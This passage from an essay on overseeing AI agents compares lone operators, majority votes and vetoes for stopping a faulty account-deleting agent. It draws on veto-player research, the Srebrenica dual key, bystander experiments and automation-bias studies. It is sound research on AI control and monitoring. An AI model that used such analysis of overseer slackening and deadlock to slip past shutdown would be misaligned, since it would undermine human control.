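People can also get around a limit by reinterpreting it. Ackerman doubts that written conditions would restrain a president in a panic, because "Lawyers are cheap" and can stretch any wording. He thinks such conditions are useful only alongside a vote by somebody else. For an automatic halt, this suggests letting one person tighten the limit but requiring several to loosen it.

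### Objections and replies

False stops are the most obvious drawback. If the five overseers review a sound agent once a day, and any one of them can stop it, they will stop it about 83 times a year. A lone operator would stop it 18 times, and a majority less than once every two years. At four hours each, the 83 stops add up to two weeks offline. After that many false stops, staff will be tempted to ignore the next one.

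How much to trust a lone alarm depends on whether the other overseers have checked. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of being faulty before anyone checks. If one overseer raises an alarm, that chance rises to 94%. But if the other four have examined the evidence independently and found nothing, it drops to 3%. This is a reason to let one person stop the agent briefly and to ask a second to confirm within the hour. With the figures above, this rule would lead to 83 short pauses a year and about eight longer stops.

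Bostrom and colleagues would expect somewhat too many stops, even from well-meaning people. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post defending those who act alone, replies that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record doesn't support their remedy, a principle of conformity. Whatever history shows about acting alone in general, pausing for an hour is one of the less harmful ways to do it.

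A more serious objection is that people may use the power to stop as a bargaining weapon. If any one of five can stop the agent, all five must consent to its running, which is the unanimity rule that Buchanan and Tullock warn about. The head of security could threaten a shutdown on the busiest day of the year unless the budget goes up. If the other four can restart the agent in four hours without that person's consent, the head of security can threaten only four hours of lost trade. The threat may be weaker still if the company records who pressed the switch and why. But if all five must agree to a restart, the person who made the threat can keep the agent off indefinitely.

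A restart may never happen even when nobody intends any harm. A member who votes for a restart may take the blame if the agent misbehaves again, while nobody is likely to blame a member who asks for another test. Even without such fears, requiring all five votes would leave 23% of sound agents off after the first vote, while requiring four would leave off about 2%. A deadline for the vote also helps, as long as the agent doesn't restart automatically when the deadline passes. If the process takes too long, Ackerman's complaint about Poland applies, and a sales team that has lost its agent for a month may quietly start another copy.

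The hardest cases are those in which stopping is dangerous. An agent stopped halfway through moving customer records may leave them split between two databases. One that balances a power grid or defends a network during an attack may do more harm by stopping than by making a few mistakes. If any one of the five overseers can stop the agent defending a network, an attacker needs to deceive or bribe only one of them to bring the defences down.

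Defenders of the single-person stop reply that the switch could move the system to a prepared and tested fallback instead of cutting the power. The fallback might be manual control or a mode in which the agent proposes changes but can't make them. Stopping then remains less risky than restarting, but only if the fallback works and trained people are available to run it. Without such a fallback, stopping is as risky as restarting, and a second person should probably confirm the stop, even though the faulty system keeps running until that person answers.

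## Do vetoes block action that is needed?

If a second person must confirm a shutdown, that person can veto it and keep a faulty agent running. Hamilton expected veto holders to obstruct out of pride or faction, but reasonable people who all want a good outcome can deadlock too. Political scientists have counted laws in European parliaments to find out how much this matters.

### Three overseers on a line

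In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) calls veto holders "veto players" and the current policy the "status quo". Greece can change a law with only a vote of its parliament. The United States needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the President, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override the President. Tsebelis assumes that each veto player has an ideal policy and accepts any proposal closer to that ideal than the status quo is. A change can therefore pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo.

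Suppose the retailer limits its agent to 60 deletions an hour, and three overseers must all agree to any change. The head of safety wants a limit of 10, the head of operations 40 and the head of sales 80. The head of safety would prefer any limit below 60 to the current one, the head of operations any limit between 20 and 60, and the head of sales any limit between 60 and 100. No new limit suits all three, so the limit stays at 60. All three want the agent to delete dead accounts and keep live ones, and they disagree only about how cautious it should be.

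Any limit between 10 and 80 would also be impossible to change, because sales would oppose lowering it and safety would oppose raising it. A limit outside that range can change. For example, if the agent had started with a limit of 100, all three would have preferred 70.

Only the two extreme overseers matter here. If the head of sales wanted 50 instead of 80, the stuck range would shrink to between 10 and 50, and all three would accept a cut from 60 to 45. The head of operations makes no difference, because any change that suits both safety and sales also suits anyone whose preference lies between theirs. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". Five overseers who think alike may therefore block less than two who disagree, and a company that judges only by the number of signatures required can misjudge how hard its rules make it to act.

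Under majority rule, safety and operations could outvote sales and cut the limit to 45. Tsebelis gives the European Union as a real example. Until the Single European Act of 1987, its governments normally decided by unanimity, so each had a veto. The Act introduced voting by qualified majority, and the member states then passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. Other things also changed in Europe in those years, so we can't tell from this case how much was due to the voting rule.

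### A deadlock preserves whatever is already happening

Tsebelis doesn't think deadlock is good or bad in itself. Whether someone should welcome vetoes depends on whether they like the status quo, and he is surprised by how often people overlook this obvious point.

For an AI system, the status quo depends on whether it runs or stops by default. When the three overseers disagree, the retailer's agent keeps running if all of them must agree to stop it, but shuts down if all of them must agree to let it continue. Someone can therefore consistently want several vetoes over a model's release and none over its shutdown, because disagreement leaves the system off in both cases.

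A veto also gives people a reason to look for a way around it. When President Mitterrand of France refused to sign the ordinances of a right-wing government, the government put the same measures to parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. Tsebelis expects judges and civil servants to make policy when lawmakers can't agree. Likewise, if the retailer's overseers are deadlocked, the night engineer may end up deciding, even though no one gave the engineer that power.

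### Holding out for someone else to pay

Sometimes the overseers agree on what to do and still don't do it, because somebody would lose by it. Scartascini, Stein and Tommasi (2008), in *Veto Players, Intertemporal Interactions and Policy Adaptability*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, ask why anyone would veto a change that benefits the country as a whole. They answer that the veto player expects to lose by it. The winners could compensate the loser, but often only later and in another area of policy, and no court will enforce a political promise. At the retailer, the sales department might accept a shutdown today in return for a bigger budget next year, if it trusted the promise.

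Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen's *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (1991) describes a related problem in governments that put off dealing with large deficits. Every group would gain if the crisis ended, but the first to give in pays the larger share of the new taxes. No group knows how much the delay hurts the others, so each holds out, hoping another will give in.

A simplified version with invented figures shows how long this can last. The safety and sales departments must both consent to shutting down the agent for repair. Both want it shut down, but whichever gives in first pays $10,000 more of the repair bill than the other. Each hour of delay costs each department $1,000, so waiting another hour to save $10,000 is worthwhile only if the other department has more than a 10% chance of giving in during that hour. Neither would give in if the chance were higher, and both would give in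 at once if it were lower, so the stable outcome is that each has about a 10% chance of giving in each hour. On average they wait five hours, in which the agent can delete 300 accounts at its limit of 60 an hour. The delay costs the two departments $10,000 between them, the same amount that was in dispute.

In general, if the loser pays G more than the winner and each side loses c per hour, the average wait is G/(2c). When delay costs each department $5,000 an hour, the wait falls to one hour. When the harm falls mostly on customers and each department loses only $100 an hour, it rises to 50 hours. Veto holders who don't suffer the harm themselves lose little by holding out. If the departments agree beforehand to split the bill equally, G is zero and neither has a reason to wait.

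Parties may also hold out to avoid blame. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, a critical review of this research, notes that parties may refuse a compromise they could accept and then blame each other for the failure. He measures this with a "sacrifice ratio", which is the distance from a player's ideal policy to the worst new policy that player would accept, divided by the distance from the ideal to the status quo. Tsebelis in effect assumes a ratio of one, because his players accept any improvement on the status quo.

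In one version, sales wants a limit of 50, safety wants 10 and the present limit is 60, which is 50 above safety's ideal. If the head of safety fears being associated with a weak compromise, and so has a ratio of one half, safety will accept only a limit within 25 of its ideal, which means 35 or lower. Sales will accept only limits between 40 and 60. No limit is acceptable to both, so it stays at 60, although both departments think that is too high.

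### What happened in European parliaments

Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, tested his theory on laws and decrees about working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries from 1981 to 1991. He treated each party in a coalition government as a veto player and found that governments whose parties stood further apart produced fewer significant laws.

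The sample had only 75 such laws, and the effect was modest. Ganghof calculates that the most divided government produced about one law fewer than a single-party government. He also notes that the result loses statistical significance without four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of them lasted very long, so they had more time to pass laws.

Ganghof's main objection is that Tsebelis mostly measured parties' positions with experts' left-right scores, which are a poor guide to what a party wants from a particular law on working hours. If the test had failed, researchers could have blamed the scores, so Ganghof doubts that its success is strong evidence. He adds that a shock can change what all the veto players want. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, left-wing governments elsewhere also cut theirs, although they didn't generally favour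 lower taxes for the rich. He thinks that finance ministers changed their minds about what high rates would achieve, and that within each country the parties' views converged until the number of veto players hardly mattered. An alarming enough AI incident might lead overseers to agree in the same way, though perhaps too late to help with that incident.

Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) ran a much larger test in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*. Their research assistants read more than 1,000 Economist Intelligence Unit country reports, checked them against OECD reports, and recorded about 5,600 economic and social reforms in 13 countries over 20 years. The researchers then compared the number of reforms each year with the distance between the most extreme parties in government, allowing for lasting differences between countries.

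Across all governments, that distance had no effect. It mattered only in minimal winning cabinets, coalitions in which every party's votes are needed for a majority. There, moving from very close parties to very distant ones meant about 5.6 fewer reforms a year, or 32% of the average of 17.7. In larger coalitions, the other parties can outvote one they don't need, while a minority government depends on opposition parties, which may hold the real veto. The theory therefore worked best where every party's consent was necessary. An AI oversight board may likewise include members whom the others can ignore, and it may overlook an engineer who can block its decisions because only that person has the password.

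Governments also introduced about 26% more reforms in years when the economy shrank. This is consistent with parties holding out for less time when delay hurts them more, though they may also agree because the crisis has changed their minds.

These studies counted reforms but did not assess whether the missing ones were needed. A government that passes 14 reforms a year instead of 21 may have lost seven good ones or avoided seven bad ones. The studies therefore support the claim that vetoes reduce action, but they provide little evidence on whether vetoes block action that is needed.

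### When the same people must deal again

Scartascini and colleagues tried to measure whether governments adapt well. They argue that veto players who expect to meet again can cooperate, and that having more of them may even help.

In their model, N parties share a budget worth 1 in each of many rounds. Of these parties, v are chosen at random as veto players, and one of those is chosen at random to propose how to divide the money. A randomly chosen party needs the money most, and if it gets the whole budget, every party gains an extra benefit α, which is less than 1. If there were only one round, the proposer would keep almost everything. Over many rounds, the parties can agree to always fund the neediest party and to stop cooperating permanently if anyone's selfish proposal passes. A selfish proposer must then pay each of the other veto players enough to make up for the loss of future cooperation,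 so the proposer has less to gain when there are more veto players.

If δ is the weight that each party gives to the next round compared with the present one, cooperation can last when

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ ((1 − α)/α) · (N/(N − 1)) · (1/v).

With five parties and α = 0.2, δ must be at least 0.71 if there are two veto players, but only 0.56 if there are four.

However, when a proposal fails in this model, every party gets nothing for that round. No veto player profits from the status quo, so some proposal always passes. The model therefore explains how vetoes can prevent a selfish decision, but it leaves out someone like the head of sales, who is content with the present limit and has no reason to agree to a change. To win that person's agreement, the others would have to promise something in a later round and then deliver it.

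Scartascini and colleagues also compared about 130 countries. They used surveys such as the Bertelsmann Transformation Index to score how well each country adapted its policies, and they used three measures of how many checks its government faced. Countries with more checks scored higher on adaptability in all six regressions, and the link was statistically significant in five. The link was no longer significant when they also controlled for an index of the conditions for cooperation, based on established parties, independent courts and stable cabinets. They call these findings preliminary. The scores are largely people's judgements of a government, and countries that are well run for other reasons may also be the ones that keep their checks.

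Another of their results is more useful for designing an oversight body. Among 22 countries with poor conditions for cooperation, those with more stable policies adapted worse (a correlation of −0.60). Among the other 95, those with more stable policies adapted better (a correlation of 0.40). A standing committee whose members need one another's support next month is more like the 95 countries, while a company and an outside evaluator who meet for the first time during an emergency may be more like the 22.

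### The two keys in Bosnia

A well-known case of a veto blocking urgent action comes from the Bosnian war. The United Nations had declared Srebrenica and five other places "safe areas", and its peacekeepers had a mandate to "deter attacks" on them. NATO supplied the aircraft, but under the "dual key" arrangement they could bomb only if both organisations consented.

The United Nations report *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999), by Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, draws on classified files and interviews. Annan had run UN peacekeeping for much of the war, so he was partly judging his own department, though he accepts that the UN shares responsibility for what happened.

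On 6 July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces attacked a Dutch peacekeepers' observation post near Srebrenica. The Dutch battalion asked that day for close air support, meaning air attacks on forces that threaten friendly troops, but got none. After a pause on the 7th, the Serbs overran the post on the 8th, and UN officers "discouraged" another request, in the report's word. On the 9th, the UN warned the Serbs to stop and prepared to use Dutch soldiers to block their way into the town. The Serbs ignored the warning on the 10th. That evening General Bernard Janvier, the French commander of UN forces in the former Yugoslavia, postponed the decision on using aircraft until the next day.

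On the morning of the 11th, the Dutch soldiers expected planes but learned that they still had to submit a request. The UN approved it around midday, but by then the aircraft that had been waiting overhead had gone back to Italy to refuel. Two Dutch jets dropped bombs in the afternoon, when Serb soldiers were already in the town. The Serbs then threatened to kill Dutch soldiers they had captured, and the bombing ended. In the following days, they murdered thousands of men and boys. By 1999, according to the United Nations report, searchers had found the remains of nearly 2,500, and several thousand more were missing.

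Governments met in London later in July and agreed to use air strikes more forcefully. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali delegated the UN's authority over air strikes to Janvier, so that civilian officials no longer had to approve them. On 28 August a shell killed more than 30 people at the Markale marketplace in Sarajevo. Janvier was away, so the British general Rupert Smith gave the UN's approval for air strikes in his place. NATO began Operation Deliberate Force on 30 August and, with a pause in early September, bombed until the middle of the month, when the Serbs agreed to withdraw their heavy weapons from around Sarajevo.

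The UN delayed the requests of 8 and 10 July within its own chain of command, before NATO had a request to approve or refuse. If the UN had held the only key, the July failure would probably still have happened, but if NATO had held it alone, the planes might have attacked earlier. The main causes were that the UN was reluctant to bomb and that the rules required its consent.

The UN had reason to be reluctant, because its soldiers on the ground were far more exposed to retaliation than NATO's pilots. In May 1995, Serb forces had taken hundreds of peacekeepers hostage after air strikes around Sarajevo. As in the example of the repair bill, the body that had to give in would also suffer the consequences.

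The dual key was still in place in August, but this time both holders turned their keys within about two days. Since both the failure and the success took place under a dual key, the number of keys can't be the whole explanation. Between July and August, a general had taken over the UN key, governments had agreed in advance to respond with force, and peacekeepers had left some of the places where the Serbs could capture them. Annan writes that "the international community found a new will after the fall of Srebrenica". Because all this changed at about the same time, we can't tell from this case how much was due to passing the key to a general.

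When nobody could agree to bomb, the planes did nothing by default while the Serb advance on the town went on. The veto on the use of force stopped NATO from acting but did not keep the situation as it was. Similarly, if two bodies must agree before a company blocks a hacked agent's access to its servers, the agent keeps its access while they argue.

### What would settle the question for AI

None of this evidence is about overseers of AI. Companies could collect better evidence by recording, for real incidents, when someone first asked for a stop, whose consent the rules required, when each person answered, and whether a later investigation found that the stop was needed. The records would have to separate refusals from missing replies, because a firm can fix missing replies with a better phone system. They should also include informal requests, because when a superior discourages someone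 from asking, as on 8 July, the official log may show no veto.

Drills would give a fairer comparison than incidents, which differ in too many ways. A company could run the same simulated fault many times, randomly assigning each drill either to one operator who can stop the agent alone or to two people who must both agree to stop it. Based on the earlier figures, the lone operator should stop the agent in 80% of the drills and the pair in 64%. To detect that difference reliably, the company would need about 120 of these drills under each rule.

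If pairs stopped far fewer than 64%, the veto holders would be blocking each other more than honest mistakes can explain. If they stopped more, talking to each other probably helped. The company would also need drills in which the agent is sound, since the second signature is meant to prevent false stops. It could then vary who pays for a shutdown. If pairs refused needed stops mainly when one member's department had to pay, the company could charge shutdowns to a common budget and keep both signatures.

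## Do people watch less carefully when others are watching too?

If any one of the retailer's five overseers can stop the agent alone, nobody can veto the stop, but somebody still has to read the log and press the switch. Each overseer has reasons to leave that to the other four. Reading the log takes time, a needless stop is embarrassing, and the accounts are equally safe whichever overseer stops the agent.

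### A game of waiting for someone else

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this situation as a game and links it to diffusion of responsibility. Each of N people decides whether to act, at the same time and without talking to the others. Anyone who acts loses K. If nobody acts, everyone loses U, which is larger than K, but a single person acting is enough to prevent that loss for everyone. A person playing alone always acts, because losing K is better than losing U.

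Suppose each of N people holds back with probability q. Someone who acts loses K for certain, while someone who holds back loses U only if the other N − 1 people hold back too, so their expected loss is U · q^(N − 1). If either loss were smaller, everyone would prefer that choice, so the two losses must be equal in any stable outcome where everyone uses the same q. This gives q = (K/U)^(1/(N − 1)), and the chance that nobody acts is q^N, or (K/U)^(N/(N − 1)).

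With K/U = 0.2, the results are as follows.

| People who could act | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

Each added overseer makes a missed stop more likely, and the chance approaches 20% as the group grows. The chance is much lower when the stakes are higher. If the loss from a missed stop (U) is a hundred times the burden of acting (K), a group of five fails to act only 0.3% of the time. But U includes only the loss that the overseers themselves feel, so it may be small if customers bear most of the harm. A company can also reduce K by promising, as Toyota does on its production lines, not to punish anyone for a needless stop.

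The game also has stable outcomes in which one particular person acts and the rest do nothing. That person makes every necessary stop without anyone duplicating the work. But people who can't talk to one another can't agree on who that person is unless the situation makes it obvious.

Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, tested this on 328 students in Mannheim, who played for small sums of money. When acting cost half of what was at stake, the theory predicted that 50% would hold back in pairs and 84% in groups of five. The actual figures were lower, at 39% and 72%, but students still held back more in the larger groups. At these rates, nobody would act in 15% of pairs and 19% of groups of five, compared with the predicted 25% and 42%.

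Diekmann then reduced the number of points one member lost by acting. In pairs where one person lost 10 points by acting and the other lost 50, with 100 at stake, only 5% of the people who stood to lose 10 held back, compared with 81% of their partners. At those rates, both would hold back in about 4% of pairs. The theory had predicted that the person with less to lose by acting would hold back more often. In groups of five, where one member had a smaller advantage (losing 40 points instead of 50), 70% of the favoured members held back. The students seem to have silently agreed on who should act only when one person was the obvious choice, and a duty roster makes that choice obvious for overseers.

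Later experiments contradict the theory's prediction that larger groups fail more often. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but that cases where nobody volunteered became rarer. They explain this with a model that includes random variation in people's choices. Some people volunteer when, by the theory's calculation, they needn't, and a larger group is more likely to contain one of them.

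### Waiting costs time

An overseer decides when to act as well as whether to act. *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) extends the game so that a victim keeps losing money until someone pays a fixed cost to help. In each period, a bystander compares that cost with the harm of waiting one more period. If acting costs c, each bystander minds a minute of delay as much as losing ℓ, and people can act at any instant, the model's formula implies an average wait of about ((n − 1)/n) · (c/ℓ) minutes for n bystanders.

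Suppose pressing the switch is as unpleasant for an overseer as watching ten more minutes of deletions. A lone overseer acts at once. On average, two overseers wait five minutes, and a group of five waits eight minutes, long enough for the agent to delete 24 accounts. The overseers are in the same contest as the two departments that each hoped the other would pay for repairs.

In Campos-Mercade's laboratory experiment, most people who were alone with the victim helped immediately. Most people in pairs waited several seconds, and people in groups of four waited longer still. Everyone knew exactly how much the victim was losing, so uncertainty about whether the victim needed help can't explain the delay. Yet victims got help sooner and more often in the larger groups, which can't happen under the model.

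The reason seems to be that people differ in how willing they are to help. About 30% of the subjects never helped in any condition. A victim with one bystander therefore had roughly a 30% chance of having one who would never help, while a victim with four had less than a 1% chance that none of them would ever help. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?*, which reports a separate experiment about giving money, also found that individuals gave less often when others could give, but that recipients ended up better off.

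This is an argument for companies to appoint more than one overseer. A company can't easily tell in advance which applicants will never press the switch, and a single overseer may be one of them.

### What bystanders do in emergencies

Research on bystanders grew out of the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, after which newspapers reported that 38 witnesses had watched and done nothing. Later research has questioned that account, but the experiments that followed the murder were careful.

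Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put each student alone in a small room to discuss college life over an intercom. Every other voice was a recording, and one of the speakers appeared to have a severe seizure. The students could not hear what the other listeners were doing. Of those who thought they alone had heard the seizure, 85% reported it before the victim's voice was cut off, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. The average times to report it were 52, 93 and 166 seconds, respectively. No student who had failed to report it within three minutes did so later.

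The students who did nothing were still concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Students in the larger groups said that they had known about the other listeners but that this made no difference to their own behaviour, yet they responded more slowly than students in smaller groups. If a company asks its overseers whether they check less because colleagues are checking too, it should not put much trust in the answers.

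Darley and Latané calculate the chance that at least one bystander helps the victim as 1 − (1 − P)^n, where P is the chance that one person, believing there are n observers, has acted by a given time. With their figures for the end of the seizure, the victim's chance of help is 85% with one bystander, 86% with two and 84% with five. Each person is less likely to help in a larger group, and this almost exactly cancels the advantage of numbers. Earlier in the seizure, it outweighs that advantage. After 45 seconds, a single bystander would have helped about half the time, and a group of five never.

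This explains how individuals can be reluctant to help while victims usually get help. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 estimates from studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations on average. If people's inclination to help follows a bell curve, a rough conversion is that an 80% chance of helping falls to about 69%.

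Fischer and colleagues found that the bystander effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, when the attacker was present, and when helping carried a physical risk. They think people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and become more agitated by it. The effect was also weaker when the bystanders knew one another. Overseers of an AI agent usually do know one another, but the emergencies they face are seldom obvious. They may see the signs without understanding them, as with the unauthorised traffic at OpenAI, and a column of deleted accounts can look like routine cleanup. The effect is therefore probably not at its weakest among overseers.

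Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I Be Helped?*, coded 219 street-camera recordings of real conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander stepped in to calm or separate the parties, or to help the victim. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would intervene by 1.1. According to *Bystander Effect*, a blog post on this research, a 2008 reanalysis of older experiments also found that help was more likely with more bystanders, at least when they could not all see each other.

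On average, about 16 people were present in the recordings and 3.8 of them, or 23%, intervened. If each person had independently had a 23% chance of intervening, nobody in a crowd of 16 would have done so about 1.5% of the time, but nobody intervened in 9% of cases. Some of the difference is because many crowds were smaller than average. The rest is probably because people step in together or hold back together, which makes a crowd equivalent to a smaller number of people deciding independently.

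### Two people checking the same machine

A bystander hears a scream without trying, but an overseer has to look for faults. Overseers can therefore slacken before they notice any problem, when each decides how closely to read. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which two people monitor one automated system.

In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues compared people working alone with two-person crews in a simulated flight task. Automated aids sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave wrong directions. Participants could detect both kinds of error by checking the other instruments. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss the unreported problems and to follow the wrong directions.

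Two people who each worked as hard as a lone person and judged independently would have missed far fewer problems than the crews did. Either the crew members made less effort, or they missed the same problems, or both, and the comparison can't show which.

In an experiment that Dietlind Cymek published in 2018, people who believed a partner was checking the same automated system checked it less often than people working alone, and they found fewer of its failures.

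Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch went on to study a robot partner in *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023). Participants inspected images of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had already checked the boards. The robot was reliable at first but later missed five defects. People working alone found about 4.2 of those five, and people following the robot found about 3.3. The latter group searched about as much of each board and took about as long, but they looked at defects without noticing them.

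A log can show that a reviewer opened every page, but not that the reviewer paid attention. People may have trusted the robot more than they would a human colleague because of its good record, so the drop may not be the same size among five people. The drop is in the same direction as Cymek's earlier result.

Hospitals have relied on double-checking for decades. In a 2021 study in *BMJ Quality & Safety*, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine to children. The hospital required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses. For 92.5% of these, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose they had calculated. The second nurse worked everything out independently for only 36 doses, or 1%. When a double-check was required, errors were about as common whether or not the nurses completed it.

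We can learn little about independent checks from this finding, because nurses almost never did them. It does show that when people are busy, a two-signature rule can produce two signatures without two independent checks. When the second check was optional, the odds of an error were about 29% lower if nurses chose to do it. Those nurses may have been more careful in other ways, or may have double-checked when something already looked odd.

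Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, described ways that extra safeguards can backfire in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He was writing about whether American nuclear plants should add more guards. Extra guards may shirk because each relies on the others, and each new guard is another person who could be working for the attackers. People may also respond to greater safety by taking more risk.

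That last danger doesn't depend on how the overseers behave. Suppose a majority vote of five overseers reduces missed stops from 20 to 5.8 in 100, as calculated earlier. The sales manager, reassured, lets the agent delete accounts four times as fast. Each missed stop now does four times as much damage, so the expected loss is about 16% higher than with one overseer and the old limit, even though the five overseers perform as well as expected.

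Research on people overseeing AI agents has barely examined whether they watch less carefully when others are watching too. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research is only beginning to examine how people oversee AI in real settings, and most earlier work is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing AI agents wears down people's ability to oversee them. Users who must approve one prompt after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop attending to what they approve. When the agent seldom needs correcting, they also lose the habit of correcting it. The argument concerns individual users, but it also matters for the comparison with groups, because a second overseer who clicks through the same prompts will probably tire in the same way. The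 lone operator who catches 80% in these calculations may not keep that up for long either.

### How much slackening is too much

The earlier five-overseer calculation gives a threshold for judging these findings. If any one of five people can stop the agent, the group does worse than a lone operator who catches 80% of real faults only if each member catches less than about 28%. If three of the five must agree, the threshold is about 67%.

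The table shows how much each rule catches as the members slacken.

| Each member catches | Caught if any one of five may stop | Caught if three of five must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.97% | 94% |
| 69% | 99.7% | 82% |
| 63% | 99.3% | 73% |
| 33% | 87% | 21% |
| 25% | 76% | 10% |

The 69% row applies the average bystander effect to the lone operator's rate, and the 63% row applies the proportional drop among the people who followed the robot. Both rates are near the point where a majority does worse than one person, but far from the point where the any-one rule does. Even in the 33% row, which uses the volunteer's dilemma with K/U at 0.2, the any-one rule does better than the lone operator, although the theory assumes that a lone operator always acts. The rule could also affect how hard people work. Each overseer is easiest to replace when any one of them can call a stop, so effort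 may fall most under the any-one rule, which is also the rule that can best tolerate the drop.

Independence matters more. If the five rely on the same report half the time, as in the earlier example, the any-one rule does worse than a lone operator when overseers are below about 61%, up from 28%. For majority rule, the threshold rises from 67% to about 73%. With overseers at 63%, the any-one rule would now barely beat a lone operator, and majority rule would be clearly worse.

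If approval fatigue also lowers the lone operator's catch rate, a group can match that operator with a lower catch rate per member. To match an operator who catches 60%, five independent members each need to catch only about 17% under the any-one rule and about 55% under majority rule. A fair comparison would test a tired individual against a tired group, but the experiments have mostly tested fresh individuals and groups.

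### An experiment that would settle it

Companies could use the agents they already have to measure whether reviewers are less careful when others are watching too. They would plant a few faults in a long log of an agent's work and ask trained reviewers to decide whether to stop the agent. Some reviewers would know they were working alone, while others would know that one or four colleagues were reading the same log. In some of these groups, the agent would be stopped only if two reviewers agreed. No reviewer would see anyone else's answer.

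Comparing real pairs with pairs formed on paper can separate shared blind spots from slackening. A paper pair consists of two people who worked alone, and a fault counts as caught if either of them caught it. If each person catches 80% of faults and their mistakes are independent, paper pairs will catch 96%. If they catch only 88%, reviewers have blind spots in common, and no change in their motivation will help. If real pairs, who knew about each other, catch even fewer, the further drop is due to slackening. Skitka's crews could have suffered from either problem, and this design would show how much of each.

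A study in which each reviewer meets one fault would need about 180 reviewers in each condition to detect, with reasonable confidence, a fall from 80% to 67% in the share of faults caught. The log should also contain harmless oddities, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

Experiments that compare lone reviewers with groups should use rare faults and long sessions. A reviewer who expects a planted fault every ten minutes stays alert, but the retailer's agent may work correctly for months before it starts deleting accounts. Laboratory studies that last an hour probably underestimate how much both lone reviewers and groups slacken, and only a trial that runs for weeks on real work could show which slackens more.

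## Who is blamed when a group decides

People may make less effort in a group partly because they expect to share the blame. If the retailer's five overseers let the agent delete 720 accounts, the chief executive may find that all five contributed to the loss and that each has an excuse.

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He rejected the usual answers of blaming whoever is at the top or the group as a whole, and preferred to look at what each person did.

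*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) sets out the standard conditions for blame. A person is responsible for a harm if their act or omission helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. At the retailer, an engineer can say that nobody told him about the deletions, a team leader can say that only the committee could stop the agent, and a committee member can say that the others would have outvoted her.

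Thompson thinks many such excuses fail. If "someone else would have done it" excuses one person, it excuses all the others too, and nobody is left to blame. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had nobody else done enough to bring about the harm. Suppose the retailer needs three votes to stop the agent and all five members vote to let it run. Any three of those votes would have been enough to keep it running, and each of the three would have been necessary if the other two members had voted to stop it, so all five members helped to cause the loss. Mohsen and Naumov's definition gives the opposite answer, because no member could have guaranteed a stop.

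Deliberate or negligent ignorance is no excuse. An executive who pays staff to finish quickly can be blamed when they skip a safety check, even without foreseeing which one, because such mistakes were likely.

### Nobody, everybody, or somebody unknown

An investigation may end without a culprit because nobody was responsible, because many people were each slightly responsible, or because the investigators couldn't tell who was responsible.

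Nobody is responsible if, for example, an unforeseeable fault made the log show deletions as archiving and the overseers decided sensibly based on that false information. Philosophers disagree about how often this happens. Philip Pettit describes a "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009) reply in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that people reach such conclusions too quickly.

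More often, several people have each done something wrong. The sales director pressed for a higher deletion limit, an engineer switched off a noisy alert, and the member who had read the log kept quiet. In another paper, Braham and van Hees call responsibility "fragmented" when people are responsible for different features of an outcome, and distinguish this from a "void", in which nobody is responsible. Dividing the blame equally would ignore what each person did. Thompson adds that even after investigators have blamed everyone as much as they deserve, the individual faults may add up to less than the harm, since switching off an alert is a small fault even if 720 customers lose their accounts.

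A committee may vote three to two in a secret ballot to let an AI agent run. Three people are then responsible, but the minutes don't show which three.

A signed record of each vote would show who voted which way, but it wouldn't help overseers who had a misleading log. Somebody also needs the job of looking for small faults that could combine dangerously. Thompson wants organisations to appoint such people in advance and hold them accountable for monitoring how the organisation works and recommending changes. If they neglect this, everyone will know whom to blame, even for a disaster with many causes. They need to be both independent and well informed, which is hard because much inside knowledge comes from friends in the organisation. Thompson admits that his solution to the problem of many hands involves even more people.

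Investigators may also avoid naming people. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 wrote that it did not aim to assign individual blame. Thompson quotes one of its co-chairs, who later said that a list of "bad actors" would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson understands the political calculation but thinks it had serious drawbacks, including leaving later decision makers with a less useful guide.

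### Experiments on passing the blame

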